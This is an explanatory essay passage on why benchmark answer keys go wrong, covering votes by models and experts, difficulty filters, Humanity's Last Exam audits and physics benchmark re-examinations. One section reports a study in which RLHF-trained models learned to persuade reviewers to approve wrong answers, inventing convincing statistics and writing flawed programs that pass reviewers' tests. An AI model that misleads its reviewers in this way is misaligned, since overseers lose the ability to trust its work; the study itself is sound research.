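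All five models are also well behind the leading ones of late 2026. A stronger model would answer more of these questions correctly, which may help more than a better rule. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* tested a rule that replaced one model's majority answer when at least five of eight responses from a second model agreed on a different answer. A more accurate second model corrected about nine wrong votes per 100 cases. But when the weakest of the three models supplied the original vote, the combination was less accurate than a plain vote over the second model's eight responses, even when the rule required six, seven or all eight to agree.

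## Agreement among human experts at the limit of their competence

Benchmark makers who distrust votes by models usually turn to human specialists. But as questions get harder, fewer people can answer them, and those people need more time than a review usually allows. Many reviewers therefore look for a flaw in the author's solution instead of solving the problem themselves. If they find none but are still unsure, they tend to accept a confident author's answer.

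These pressures have different effects on a label, depending on whether reviewers see the proposed answer first.

| Pressure | Reviewers answer blind | Reviewers see the proposed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Few qualified people | Fewer votes to cancel individual slips, and a small field may share a mistaken belief | The same |
| Too little time | Guesses, which mostly scatter | Missed errors, which count as approval |
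| Checking the given reasoning | Does not arise | Reviewers follow the author into the same mistake |
| Deference to confidence | Does not arise unless voters confer | Reviewers with doubts approve anyway |

Suppose three reviewers each notice a particular kind of error 30% of the time. If they work independently, all three miss 34% of such errors (0.7³), but if the same plausible step in the author's reasoning misleads all of them, they can all miss up to 70%. Reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam had only minutes per question and faced most of these pressures at once.

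Even deciding whether a question is sound can be difficult. For *Healthy LLMs?* (2025), a test of what models know about British public health guidance, two experts checked 150 multiple-choice questions that a model had written. They agreed on 81% of them, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.39, because two reviewers approving questions at random at the same rates would have agreed on about 69%. A third expert then joined them to settle the disagreements, but this step can't catch errors the first two both made.

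### How GPQA tested its questions

The makers of GPQA, the set of 448 science questions that includes GPQA Diamond, had specialists answer one another's questions blind:

1. A specialist in biology, physics or chemistry writes a question with four options.
2. A second specialist in the same field answers it and comments, and the author can revise it.
3. Another specialist answers the revised version.
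4. Three skilled people from other fields try to answer it, with unrestricted access to the web.

*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that specialists who had PhDs or were working towards them chose the question author's answer 65% of the time. Non-specialists chose it 34% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, after spending an average of more than half an hour on each question.

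Specialists make mistakes too, so the 65% agreement does not mean that 35% of the keys were wrong. In about a quarter of the disagreements, the specialist later explained what they had got wrong. Counting those cases as agreement raises the figure to 74% (0.65 + 0.25 × 0.35). But the extra nine points are weaker evidence than the original 65, because deference to the author could have influenced the specialists who changed their minds.

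GPQA Diamond has a stricter rule. Both specialists must have chosen the author's answer, or one must have chosen it while the other made a clear, identifiable mistake. Most of the non-specialists must also have answered incorrectly.

The value of this rule depends on how often specialists share an author's mistakes. Let q be the share of submitted questions with a wrong key. Let a be the chance that a specialist chooses the key when it is right, and b the chance when it is wrong. If both specialists must match the key and they err independently, then

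share of wrong keys among the questions kept = qb² / (qb² + (1 − q)a²).

If 15% of the submitted keys are wrong and specialists choose a wrong key only 10% of the time, then a, the rate at which they choose a correct key, must be about 75% to produce the observed 65% agreement. In that case, just 0.3% of the kept keys are wrong. If specialists choose the wrong keys half the time, 8.8% of the kept keys are wrong. Requiring blind agreement therefore removes nearly all of an author's isolated mistakes but far fewer of the mistakes that are common in the field. The non-specialists' failure adds no support for a key, because anyone who finds the true answer to a miskeyed question is marked wrong.

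Non-experts can do little to check the remaining labels. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a statistical search for wrong answer keys that treated GPQA's labels as correct, because non-experts could not reliably judge them. The search still flagged six of 165 questions. On these, weaker models seemed to answer almost at random, while stronger ones converged on a plausible option that the key marks wrong. Either a well-designed wrong option or a wrong key would produce this pattern, but the audit counted all six as false alarms because it assumed the key was correct.

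GPQA's rule also limits how hard the questions can be. A question gets into Diamond only if specialists can answer it, so the same rule can't work for a benchmark that most specialists would fail.

### What a majority of eye specialists missed

Medical researchers have compared a vote directly with a more careful standard. Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, and doctors grade the damage from photographs as none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative (the most advanced stage). In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) had three retina specialists grade 1,813 photographs separately. The specialists then discussed every photograph they disagreed on and settled on a grade. Three general ophthalmologists also graded the set but did not join the discussion.

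The table shows the share of moderate or worse disease that each group found, taking the specialists' final grades as correct. The last row is calculated from the paper's counts.

| Graders | Share found |
|---|---|
| Retina specialists, individually | 74–82% |
| Majority of the three specialists | 88.1% |
| Ophthalmologists, individually | 75–76% |
| Majority of the three ophthalmologists | 83.8% |
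| Majority of all six | 84.8% |

Voting helped both groups, but the specialists' majority still missed 25 of the 210 photographs with moderate or worse disease. It graded 22 of those 25, and 58 of the 125 mild cases, as showing no disease. Discussion changed 113 grades, raising 97 of them. Adding the three ophthalmologists to the panel made the vote slightly worse, perhaps because an even number of graders can tie.

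A retina specialist also looked for the causes of the 193 errors in the ophthalmologists' majority grades. The most common cause, at 36%, was a missed microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a vessel wall, which usually made the grade too low. Another 20% came from artifacts such as dust on the camera lens, which usually made the grade too high. One grader may spot a bulge that another overlooks, but dust can look like a lesion to all of them. Dust on the lens also appears in the same place across many photographs.

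On the whole, though, the misses were close to independent. If the three ophthalmologists had missed cases independently at their individual rates, their majority would have missed about 15% of the moderate or worse disease, and it actually missed 16%. By contrast, the nine language models in Kohli's study shared so many errors that their votes were equivalent to about two independent ones.

Discussion probably helped because a specialist who had seen a lesion could point to it and the others could look again. Some of the changes were matters of convention, because the specialists also agreed on sharper boundaries between grades. They considered the result more precise than everyday practice.

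The final grades came from the same three people who had voted, so they are still not an external check. The three discussed only the photographs they had graded differently. If all of them overlooked the same lesion and gave the same grade, the mistake became part of the standard.

The choice of standard also affected how much a grading program appeared to improve. Krause and colleagues measured how well the program ranked photographs with moderate or worse disease above the others, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Successive improvements raised its score from 0.942 to 0.986 against the final grades, but only from 0.952 to 0.986 against the specialists' majority vote, a gain nearly a quarter smaller.

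### Answers that persuade reviewers

Unlike a photograph to be graded, a proposed solution usually includes reasons to accept it. Developers often train language models on human approval. People rate responses, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the language model learns to write responses that score well. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how this training affects the people who check the answers.

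The experiments used two models with 7 billion parameters. In the reading task, reviewers saw the model's argument and had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a long passage was correct. In the programming task, students had ten minutes to judge a program and could write and run their own tests. The table shows how often reviewers approved wrong answers.

| Task and source of the training signal | Before training | After training |
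|---|---|---|
| Reading, human judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy hardly changed. Reviewers spent at least as much time on the trained models' answers, so carelessness does not explain the difference. When Wen, Zhong and their team trained models on true correctness instead, wrong answers misled reviewers far less often.

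The change matters even more for a vote. If 11 reviewers judged independently and every wrong answer had the average chance of approval in the first row, a majority would approve 27% of the wrong answers before training and 85% after it.

Before training, the reading model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which reviewers easily noticed. After training, it argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics.

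The programming result shows how reviewers with the same habits can make the same errors. In a pilot study, reviewers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests. The trained model's wrong programs could then pass every test that reviewers wrote, so adding more reviewers with the same habits would not have helped much. In one example, the trained model's program passed 27% of the full test set, while the untrained model's program passed 58% but was easier to recognise as wrong.

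Wen and colleagues did not test subject specialists or reviewers with unlimited time, and both models are small by the standards of 2026. The results still apply to answer keys, because models now help write and repair them. In HLE-Verified, for instance, models could propose revisions to flawed questions. An expert who checks such a revision has much the same task as the reviewers in the study, usually with more knowledge but on far harder material.

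### When expert opinion is the only standard

Nobody can quickly find out which of two research projects would turn out better, so *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used researchers' opinions to test whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. A model wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Each proposal went to four of them, who scored it alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

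A pair of proposals could enter the benchmark if one researcher was strongly confident about both and scored them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference became the label, so each of the 92 labels is one person's opinion after a conversation with one colleague.

To estimate human performance, Baig and colleagues compared the labels with the scores of the two researchers who had not taken part in that conversation. The scores matched the labels 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 48% of the labels at low reasoning effort and needed maximum effort to reach 60%. The other models were close to the 50% expected from guessing.

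The 77% applies only to unusually clear cases. For proposals that answered the same prompt, agreement with other researchers was much lower before the final filtering:

| Preferences | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| The same, averaged with the discussion partner's scores | 57% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |

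Averaging, the nearest equivalent to a vote, did not help. Discussion seemed to help only when researchers were strongly confident afterwards, although each row for strong confidence is based on 44 to 76 comparisons.

The conversations suggest why discussion had such a limited effect. In about a third of the disagreements, someone had misread a proposal, found it confusing or missed earlier work, and a colleague can correct mistakes like these. In another 44%, the researchers expected different experimental results or weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently, and they had nothing like a lesion to point to as evidence.

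TASTE measures both how well a model predicts which proposal these researchers prefer and how well it judges which proposal would lead to better research, and the two are easy to confuse. The researchers' opinions are the correct labels for their own preferences, so a model with a low score is bad at predicting those preferences. Predicting them well is useful in itself, since a model that can do so could stand in for some of the researchers' feedback. But the labels may be wrong about which proposal would lead to better research, so a low score on that question has several possible explanations.

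Under the earlier formula for two raters, if researchers are equally accurate and err independently, 77% agreement means that each is right either 87% or 13% of the time. In the first case, a perfect judge would score 87%, and a model that scores 60% is right about 64% of the time. In the second, a perfect judge would score 13%, and the same model is right about 36% of the time. Few people would believe the second case, but the researchers could also reach the same agreement rate because they share a preference that has little to do with whether a project succeeds.

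Some evidence suggests that the researchers and the models had different priorities. Baig, Joren and Benton asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, which was more feasible and which was more novel. The models' overall preferences correlated with their own ratings of importance (0.56 to 0.83) and were almost unrelated to their ratings of novelty. The researchers' labels correlated with the models' novelty ratings (0.36 to 0.51) but only weakly with their importance ratings. Nobody has carried out the projects to find out whether novelty or importance is the better guide to good research. The difference counts against the models if novelty is, and against the researchers if importance is and the models can recognise it.

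Models often focused on how well a proposal answered its prompt, despite instructions not to, and this seems to explain part of their low scores. Fable 5 matched 69% of the labels when the proposals came from different prompts and 31% when they came from the same one. Hiding the prompt raised five models' accuracy on same-prompt pairs by an average of 17 points, though there were only 18 such pairs.

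The benchmark is also small, so each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way. Without the four proposals that appear most often, the best model scores 62% and the estimate for humans falls to 70%.

Measuring outcomes avoids part of this problem. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended AI research tasks and measured how much compute their experiments needed to reach a given result. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). This is consistent with the TASTE results, because designing experiments for a fixed problem is a different skill from choosing between proposals. TasteVal can also show that a model outperforms the experts, whereas on TASTE a model loses a point whenever it is right and the expert who supplied the label is wrong.

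### The case for relying on experts

Despite these problems, expert agreement is often right. A majority vote of the retina specialists found more disease than any one of them did, with false reports of moderate or worse disease in only 10 of 1,603 photographs. When there is no time for adjudication, using the majority vote is much better than relying on one specialist.

GPQA Diamond's labels have also held up well. Vals AI's record of test results, *GPQA Diamond*, lists three models at about 95% as of September 2026. If many more than 5% of the labels were wrong, models could score that high only by repeating the authors' mistakes or by having seen the answers. Both are possible, but the simplest explanation is that the great majority of the labels are right.

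In many fields, decision-makers have no better evidence than agreement among experts. The outcome of a research project may take years to become clear, so a funder who has to choose between two proposals today has good reason to ask people who have done similar work. Baig and colleagues make the same case for their benchmark, arguing that human judgement is the only available standard for the tasks that are hardest to verify.

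That is a good reason to use expert labels, but it does not make them accurate enough for every comparison. Even on the favourable reading of TASTE, where each researcher is right 87% of the time, about one label in eight is wrong. Such labels can expose a model that judges proposals badly, but they can't show whether a model has become better than the researchers, because a perfect judge would disagree with every label that is wrong.

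## How choosing hard questions collects wrong keys

The makers of the hardest benchmarks try each expert-written question on current models and keep it only if the models' answers fail to match the key. A sound question passes this test when the models cannot solve it, but a question with a wrong key also passes if the models solve it correctly or make a different mistake from the question writer's. The makers cannot distinguish these cases by the mismatch alone.

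Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 5% of them with wrong keys, and a filter keeps only the questions that models fail. If models disagree with the key on 95% of those 50 questions, and match it on the rest by luck or by repeating the author's mistake, 47.5 wrong keys pass the filter on average. The filter also keeps however many of the 950 sound questions the models fail.

| Sound questions the models solve | Sound questions kept | Wrong keys kept | Wrong keys as a share of those kept |
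|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 665 | 47.5 | 7% |
| 90% | 95 | 47.5 | 33% |
| 98% | 19 | 47.5 | 71% |

This is an application of Bayes' rule. If π is the share of wrong keys among the candidates, d the chance that models disagree with a wrong key, and s the share of sound questions they solve, then

share of wrong keys among the questions kept = πd / (πd + (1 − π)(1 − s)).

The odds that a kept question has a wrong key are the original odds multiplied by d/(1 − s). Those odds double each time models halve 1 − s, the share of sound questions they fail. The filter raises the odds by discarding sound questions, not by adding wrong keys, and it discards more sound questions as models improve.

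As models solve more of the sound candidate questions, makers who want a benchmark of a fixed size have to collect more candidates, and they end up with more wrong keys. If models solve 30% of the sound candidates, filling an exam of 2,500 questions takes about 3,500 candidates and leaves 167 wrong keys in the exam. If models solve 98%, it takes about 37,600 candidates and leaves nearly 1,800 wrong keys.

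Reviewers can remove wrong keys after the filter, but their task also gets harder as models improve. To bring the share of wrong keys back to the original 5%, they would have to catch 26% of them in the first row of the table and 98% in the last, without rejecting any sound questions.

The result also depends on the assumption that models rarely repeat an author's mistake. If they repeated half of those mistakes, d would be 50%, and the middle row would end with 21% wrong keys instead of 33%. Shared errors make a majority vote less reliable, but they help here because the filter rejects a wrong key whenever the models make the same mistake as the author.

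### Humanity's Last Exam

Phan and colleagues ran every submission past several leading models of 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. A question with a free-form answer passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could pass if one model got it right, to allow for a lucky guess. Only questions that passed went to the reviewers for their brief check. Contributors competed for $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Contributors whose questions were accepted also earned co-authorship of the paper.

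Models scored poorly on the finished exam, but they solved most of what contributors submitted. The organisers logged over 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000, fewer than one in five, produced questions that stumped the models. If 5% of the attempts had wrong keys, the models must have solved about 85% of the rest, which is much closer to the middle row of the table than to the first.

In 2025, FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, audited the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It found that published research directly contradicted 29 ± 3.7% of the answers. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the audit combined human review with AI analysis, and the company released a smaller set of vetted questions.

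One question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The answer key lists oganesson. FutureHouse objected that only five atoms of it have ever been made, that chemists expect it to be a solid, and that published figures for the Earth's noble gases omit it.

Another question asked how long a single-dose ampule remains usable after it is opened in a sterile environment. The answer key gives one hour. FutureHouse and an independent expert read the American pharmacy standard as allowing an hour only for vials and requiring ampules to be used immediately. A slide available online makes one hour look correct, and AI research tools that rely on it often give that answer. The question writer may have made the same mistake from the same slide, in which case the exam gives tools credit for repeating it.

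After this criticism, the organisers ran the review mentioned earlier, which had a disagreement rate of about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to count as disagreement. Phan and colleagues report 15.4% for all the exam's public questions.

The counting rule explains much of the gap between 18% and 29%. When one objection is enough, the rate rises with the number of reviewers, even if the keys are sound. If three reviewers each wrongly and independently object to 5% of sound questions, about 14% of those questions will get at least one objection (1 − 0.95³). But a stricter rule keeps a wrong key when only one reviewer knows the relevant fact. The organisers consider the one-dissenter rule close to FutureHouse's method, and it gives a similar figure. The two audits also covered slightly different subjects, and an expert who disagrees with a key may be wrong.

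### The filter or the prizes

FutureHouse blamed the practice of rewarding people for questions that models fail. It believed this led people to write trick questions so convoluted that authors and reviewers lost track of what the questions meant.

The filter alone could also have produced error rates of this size. If the 70,000 attempts were the candidates and 95% of those with wrong keys passed the filter, only 3.5% of the attempts needed wrong keys for 18% of the 13,000 surviving questions to have them. For 29% of the surviving questions to have wrong keys, 5.7% of the attempts needed them. Such rates are common in benchmarks not filtered for difficulty. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) cites estimates that at least 3.3% of labels are wrong on average across ten widely used test sets, and that 6.5% of MMLU questions contain errors.

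Some of the attempts were presumably rewrites of the same question. This doesn't change the calculation if each rewrite is as likely as a new question to have a wrong key, because an author who keeps rewriting until the models fail is applying the filter by hand. But if the reviewers who cut the 13,000 questions to 2,500 removed questions with wrong keys more often than those with sound ones, the starting rate must have been higher than these figures.

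Prizes can make wrong keys more common even before selection. An author who is paid to defeat models will look for obscure facts and tricky wording, and is more likely to make mistakes there than with familiar material. The effects of prizes and selection multiply, so if prizes doubled the odds of a wrong key among all the questions written, they also doubled the odds among the questions kept.

But without the filter, the prizes would have had to raise the error rate among all attempts to at least 18%. With the filter, an ordinary error rate is enough to produce the same result, so the filter probably explains more of the wrong keys than the prizes do. An audit that included the rejected attempts could test this directly by showing how often authors were wrong before selection.

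### What "revised" means in HLE-Verified

HLE-Verified, by Zhai and colleagues, lists 1,143 of the exam's 2,500 questions as revised. The reviewers judged the question, the answer and the rationale separately, and a change to any of the three could count as a revision, so the 1,143 can include questions whose original answers were correct.

The rationale was the weakest part. Among the questions the team did not confirm at the first stage, about half of the answers were fully valid, but more rationales were invalid than valid. A bad rationale does not affect scores, because graders look only at the answer. Many faults in the questions themselves were also minor. In computer science, 95% were errors of notation or formatting that obscured the meaning.

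Two of the published cases show the difference:

- A chemistry question gave the wrong molecular masses, so no lipid could satisfy its equation. The team corrected the masses and recorded no fault in the answer.
- A computer science question concerned speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. It asked what share of the draft is accepted when the same model plays both roles. The key said less than 1, because different hardware routines round numbers differently. The team changed it to exactly 1, which is what the mathematics of the method implies.

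The second case counts as a wrong answer, although an engineer who had watched the software run might defend the original key.

The paper's test results allow a rough estimate of how many revisions could affect scores. Zhai and colleagues ran models on the exam's text-only questions before and after the revision. GPT-5.2 gained 38.04 points on questions whose text or answer changed and 9.95 points on the full set. If the unchanged questions contributed nothing to the gain, the changed ones must make up about 26% of the set (9.95/38.04). Results from four other models give the same figure, and results from two more give 24% and 29%. So the revision changed the text or answer of roughly a quarter of the text-only questions, well below the 46% of the exam that the paper lists as revised.

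The 689 questions that the project left as uncertain may contain further wrong keys, but their number also reflects the limits of the project. Zhai's team attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where reviewers could settle disputes objectively. In physics, engineering and the humanities, most of the unconfirmed question statements were marked uncertain rather than wrong. (Physicists have re-graded the exam's physics questions separately.)

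### Testing the selection effect directly

Comparing the questions that every model misses with those that every model solves tests the selection argument more directly than auditing a finished exam, which cannot show how its wrong keys got there. If the argument is right, wrong keys should be common in the first group and rare in the second.

Nananukul and Kejriwal made this comparison with twelve models and 3,076 questions from four medical benchmarks. The models all missed the same 107 questions and all solved the same 1,448. A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, then audited the answer keys for three groups of questions without seeing the twelve models' answers or which group each question came from. It had to choose its own answer before rating the key. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, re-examined every objection, and an objection stood only if this reviewer also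 rejected the key.

| Questions | Audited | Flagged | Key wrong or outdated | Another answer equally defensible | Ambiguous or flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed by all twelve models | 107 | 65 (61%) | 19 | 22 | 24 |
| Four leading models disagree | 445 | 60 (13%) | 6 | 15 | 39 |
| Solved by all twelve models | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pattern remains if only wrong and outdated keys count, with 18% in the first group, 1% in the second and none in the third.

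The main weakness is that the auditor was a model and may share mistakes with the twelve it was checking, even though it could not see their answers. On 94 of the 107 questions, at least eight models had agreed on one answer other than the key. The audit flagged 59 of these, and on 45 of those the second reviewer chose the same answer as the models. Either a faulty key or a misconception common to language models would produce that result. No clinician has settled the disputed questions, and Nananukul and Kejriwal describe them as needing review.

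Some of the 107 questions are defective regardless of how models answer them. One depends on a figure that the dataset does not include, and in another, typing errors garble the option marked correct.

In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) avoided the problem of using a model as the auditor by choosing images that people had already relabelled. In the main test, Guo applied various filters to 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into 1,000 classes, and counted how many of the remaining images had a wrong label.

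| Images | Share with a wrong label |
|---|---|
| All | 11.1% |
| Missed by one standard classifier, ResNet-50 | 28% |
| Missed by all 66 classifiers | 61% |

A second, independent relabelling puts the last figure at 69%. Guo relates these shares by the formula

θ = πc / f,

where θ is the share of wrong labels among the survivors, π their share in the whole set, c the fraction of wrongly labelled images that survive, and f the fraction of all images that survive. This is Bayes' rule again, with c in the place of d.

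Only 3.8% of the images were misclassified by all 66 classifiers, so the formula gives c as about 21%. The same arithmetic gives less than 2% for correctly labelled images. The worked example kept d fixed at 95%, but a real filter with many models also removes most of the wrong labels, because one of the 66 classifiers will often make the same mistake as the person who labelled the image. Correct labels are still much less likely to pass the filter.

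Only 11% of the images that survived this filter were the hard cases a benchmark maker would want, with a correct label and a single object that no classifier could name. Another 26% had correct labels but showed several objects, so a classifier could be marked wrong for naming another object in the picture.

Guo's results for CIFAR-10, a simpler set of images, suggest that the filter may get worse as models improve. Only 0.8% of CIFAR-10's labels are wrong, but about half were wrong among the 13 to 36 images left by the strictest filters built from the most accurate group of classifiers. A single CIFAR-10 classifier typically let through 47% of the wrongly labelled images, close to the 53% for an ImageNet classifier. But it let through far fewer of the correctly labelled ones, so wrong labels made up more of what remained.

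Developers who train a model on its own failures face the same problem. *When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (2026) examined 100 cases in which a model that answers questions about images disagreed with the stored label. The model was wrong in only 45 cases, while the label was wrong in 37 and the other 18 were ambiguous. Training on the wrong labels would have taught the model to contradict what the image shows.

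### When the filter does little harm

Two image benchmarks built from model failures do not have the expected excess of wrong labels. One of them, ImageNet-A, consists of photographs that a classifier got wrong. When one annotator relabelled a sample of 200 without seeing any model's output, about 10% of the labels were wrong (95% interval 5–16%), no more than in ImageNet itself. This estimate is rough because the annotator could not decide on 60 of the images.

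AdVQA contains image questions that people wrote to fool models. Guo counted an answer as disputed if fewer than half of ten annotators gave it. AdVQA had fewer disputed answers (10.5%) than VQA v2, an ordinary set of image questions (19.2%), although Guo had expected it to have more.

Both benchmarks had a human check after the filter. Annotators selected clear images of a single object for ImageNet-A, and questions that annotators judged invalid were removed from AdVQA. The check plausibly explains the good results, although Guo proposed that explanation for AdVQA only after seeing the figures.

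Checking the labels does not always remove all the wrong ones. ImageNet-Hard, another benchmark of images that a model misclassified, excludes 2,280 images whose labels were debatable. By Guo's count, 32% of the images it took from ImageNet still have no correct label.

Another safeguard is to compare models of different strength instead of looking for questions that all of them fail. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how a developer dropped training questions on which a strong model did worse than a weak one, because such questions are more likely to have wrong answer keys. A benchmark maker could apply the same rule, but would lose some sound questions that mislead mainly the stronger models.

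The most reliable remedy is to verify the surviving items, but this can leave very few. Guo started with 5,735 ImageNet images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong, and kept only the 444 that both relabellings agreed showed the labelled class and nothing else. A separate group of 36 models scored 22% on the full set and 44% on the 444, so the verified images were still hard. To verify Humanity's Last Exam in the same way, its makers would need specialists who can solve each question independently.

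## What wrong keys do to benchmark scores

Until specialists check every key in this way, wrong keys stay in a benchmark and affect the score of every model that takes it. A model can earn a point in two ways. Either its answer and the key are both right, or both are wrong and happen to be the same:

score = P(both right) + P(both wrong, with the same answer).

Let w be the share of questions with wrong keys, t the model's accuracy on the other, sound questions, and m the share of wrong keys that the model matches. Then

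score = (1 − w)t + wm.

If the model gives the correct answer to a share u of the miskeyed questions, its true accuracy is (1 − w)t + wu. Subtracting this from the score leaves

score − true accuracy = w(m − u).

The score is too low if the model gives the correct answer to miskeyed questions more often than it gives the key's wrong answer, and too high if it gives the key's wrong answer more often. Some miskeyed questions have no single correct answer, so u is undefined for them, but they still affect the score because a model gains the point if it happens to give the key's answer.

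If a fraction w of the keys are wrong, a perfect model scores 1 − w, because it never matches a wrong key. With 30% of the keys wrong, it scores 70%. A model that matched every key, including the wrong ones, would score 100%, although its true accuracy would be at most 70%.

Wrong keys can also put two models in the wrong order. Suppose an exam has 100 questions, each with one correct answer, and 30 of the keys are wrong.

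| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the 70 sound questions | 67 | 65 |
| Right on the 30 miskeyed questions | 28 | 6 |
| Wrong keys matched | 0 | 24 |
| True accuracy | 95% | 71% |
| Score | 67% | 89% |

Model B scores 22 points higher than Model A, although A answers 24 more questions correctly. On the questions with correct keys, A is only two ahead, so matching three wrong keys would have been enough for B to overtake it.

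A model could match that many wrong keys if it learned from the same faulty sources as the question writers, or if the answer key leaked into its training data. A developer choosing between these two models by score would pick the worse one.

### Wrong keys as a share of recorded errors

A small share of wrong keys has little effect on most scores, but it can account for most of a strong model's recorded errors. If a model never matches a wrong key, its recorded errors consist of all the miskeyed questions plus its own mistakes on the sound ones. The share due to wrong keys is

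w / (w + (1 − w)(1 − t)).

The table shows this share when 5% of the keys are wrong.

| Accuracy on sound questions | Score | Recorded errors | Share due to wrong keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 52.5% | 10% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 14.5% | 34% |
| 95% | 90.25% | 9.75% | 51% |
| 99% | 94.05% | 5.95% | 84% |

Most of the last model's "mistakes" are the question writers' mistakes, so they are a poor guide to what the model cannot do. Wrong keys also hide progress. If a model improves from 95% to 99% on the sound questions, it eliminates four fifths of its own errors, but its recorded errors fall by only 39%.

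### Six physics benchmarks re-examined

In September 2026, a team based mainly at Yale University published *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, an audit that separates these sources of error. Faculty and graduate researchers re-examined text-only questions from six benchmarks. Three of them, PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics, contain problems like those in textbooks, exams and student olympiads. Experts wrote original questions for the other three: the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE-Physics); CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter theory; and CritPt, which covers many areas of current research.

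On HLE-Physics and the three exercise-based benchmarks, reviewers examined every question that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had failed in a separate run of up to five attempts per question. They also examined all 50 questions on CMT-Benchmark and 56 of the 70 on CritPt, whether or not the model had failed them. They assigned each fault to one of three sources. The first column of figures includes questions that are ambiguous or missing an assumption, which count as wrong keys here because they have no single correct answer.

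| Benchmark | Wrong key | Grader error | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| CritPt | 21 | unknown | 5 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | unknown | 2 |

On the first four benchmarks, the model was at fault in 12 of 250 recorded errors, or 5%. Wrong keys accounted for 57% and graders for 38%. The paper also puts the share for wrong keys at 63% across all six benchmarks, but that figure combines recorded errors on the first four with flawed questions on CritPt and CMT-Benchmark.

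Some of the keys were plainly wrong. The answer to one HLE-Physics question is the ratio of two quantities, each of the form 1 − cos θ. This ratio can't be negative, but the key gives −√2. The algebra behind the key was right until the last step, which should have given 2 − √2. A CritPt question about the energy of a magnetic system doesn't specify which of two common conventions to use, and they give energies that differ by a factor of four.

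The team then reran the models on the corrected benchmarks. It had dropped the flawed questions from the first four benchmarks and repaired them where possible in CMT-Benchmark and CritPt. All scores in the table are averages over four attempts, except the original CritPt scores, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured over five.

| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
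|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3% → 78.7% | 47.0% → 75.7% | 41.0% → 64.9% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0% → 87.2% | 53.5% → 85.2% | 50.5% → 78.1% |
| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3% → 87.5% | 28.6% → 78.2% | 17.7% → 54.6% |
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 26.5% → 90.2% | 39.5% → 87.6% | 46.5% → 89.9% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 → 74 | 13.0% → 94.6% | 7.5% → 84.8% | 11.3% → 87.8% |
| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 83.0% → 92.1% | 78.3% → 87.8% | 86.5% → 90.9% |

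The rise on HLE-Physics comes almost entirely from dropping questions. GPT-5.6 Sol's original score equals about 96 correct answers out of 202, and its corrected score equals about 91 out of 116. The result therefore depends on whether the reviewers were right to drop 86 questions, or 43% of the set. That is much higher than the 15% to 29% that other audits of Humanity's Last Exam found, perhaps because the physicists also counted missing assumptions. The gain is also much larger than the roughly ten points that GPT-5.2 gained from HLE-Verified's revision of the whole exam.

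Two reviewers independently classified 84 of the 98 recorded errors on HLE-Physics and agreed on 60 of them. A third reviewer settled the disagreements. In 13 of these, one reviewer blamed the benchmark and the other blamed the model. GPT-5.6 Sol would still score about 71% even if all 13 questions belonged in the set and it always failed them. But the reviewers, who were PhD students, saw the model's response and a preliminary AI review before deciding, so they could both have been persuaded of the same mistake and agreed on it.

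CMT-Benchmark is a better test of how wrong keys affect scores, because the team kept 49 of the 50 questions when correcting it and used the same grader before and after. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 26 points from the corrections. Its original score was equivalent to 30.5 correct answers, but only 20 of the questions were sound, so it must have matched the original key on at least 10.5 of the 30 flawed questions, or 35%. That is plausible, since a model can often guess which assumption the author forgot to state.

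Repairs can also make a question easier. One question on CMT-Benchmark asks which of four statements about a model of magnetism are true. The original key listed the first and third, and GPT-5.6 Sol chose the first and second. The reviewer added several missing details, including the number of dimensions, and changed the key to the first three statements. GPT-5.6 Sol then chose all three. The added details were necessary for a unique answer, but they also pointed to distinctions the model might otherwise have missed.

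### Wrong keys and faulty graders

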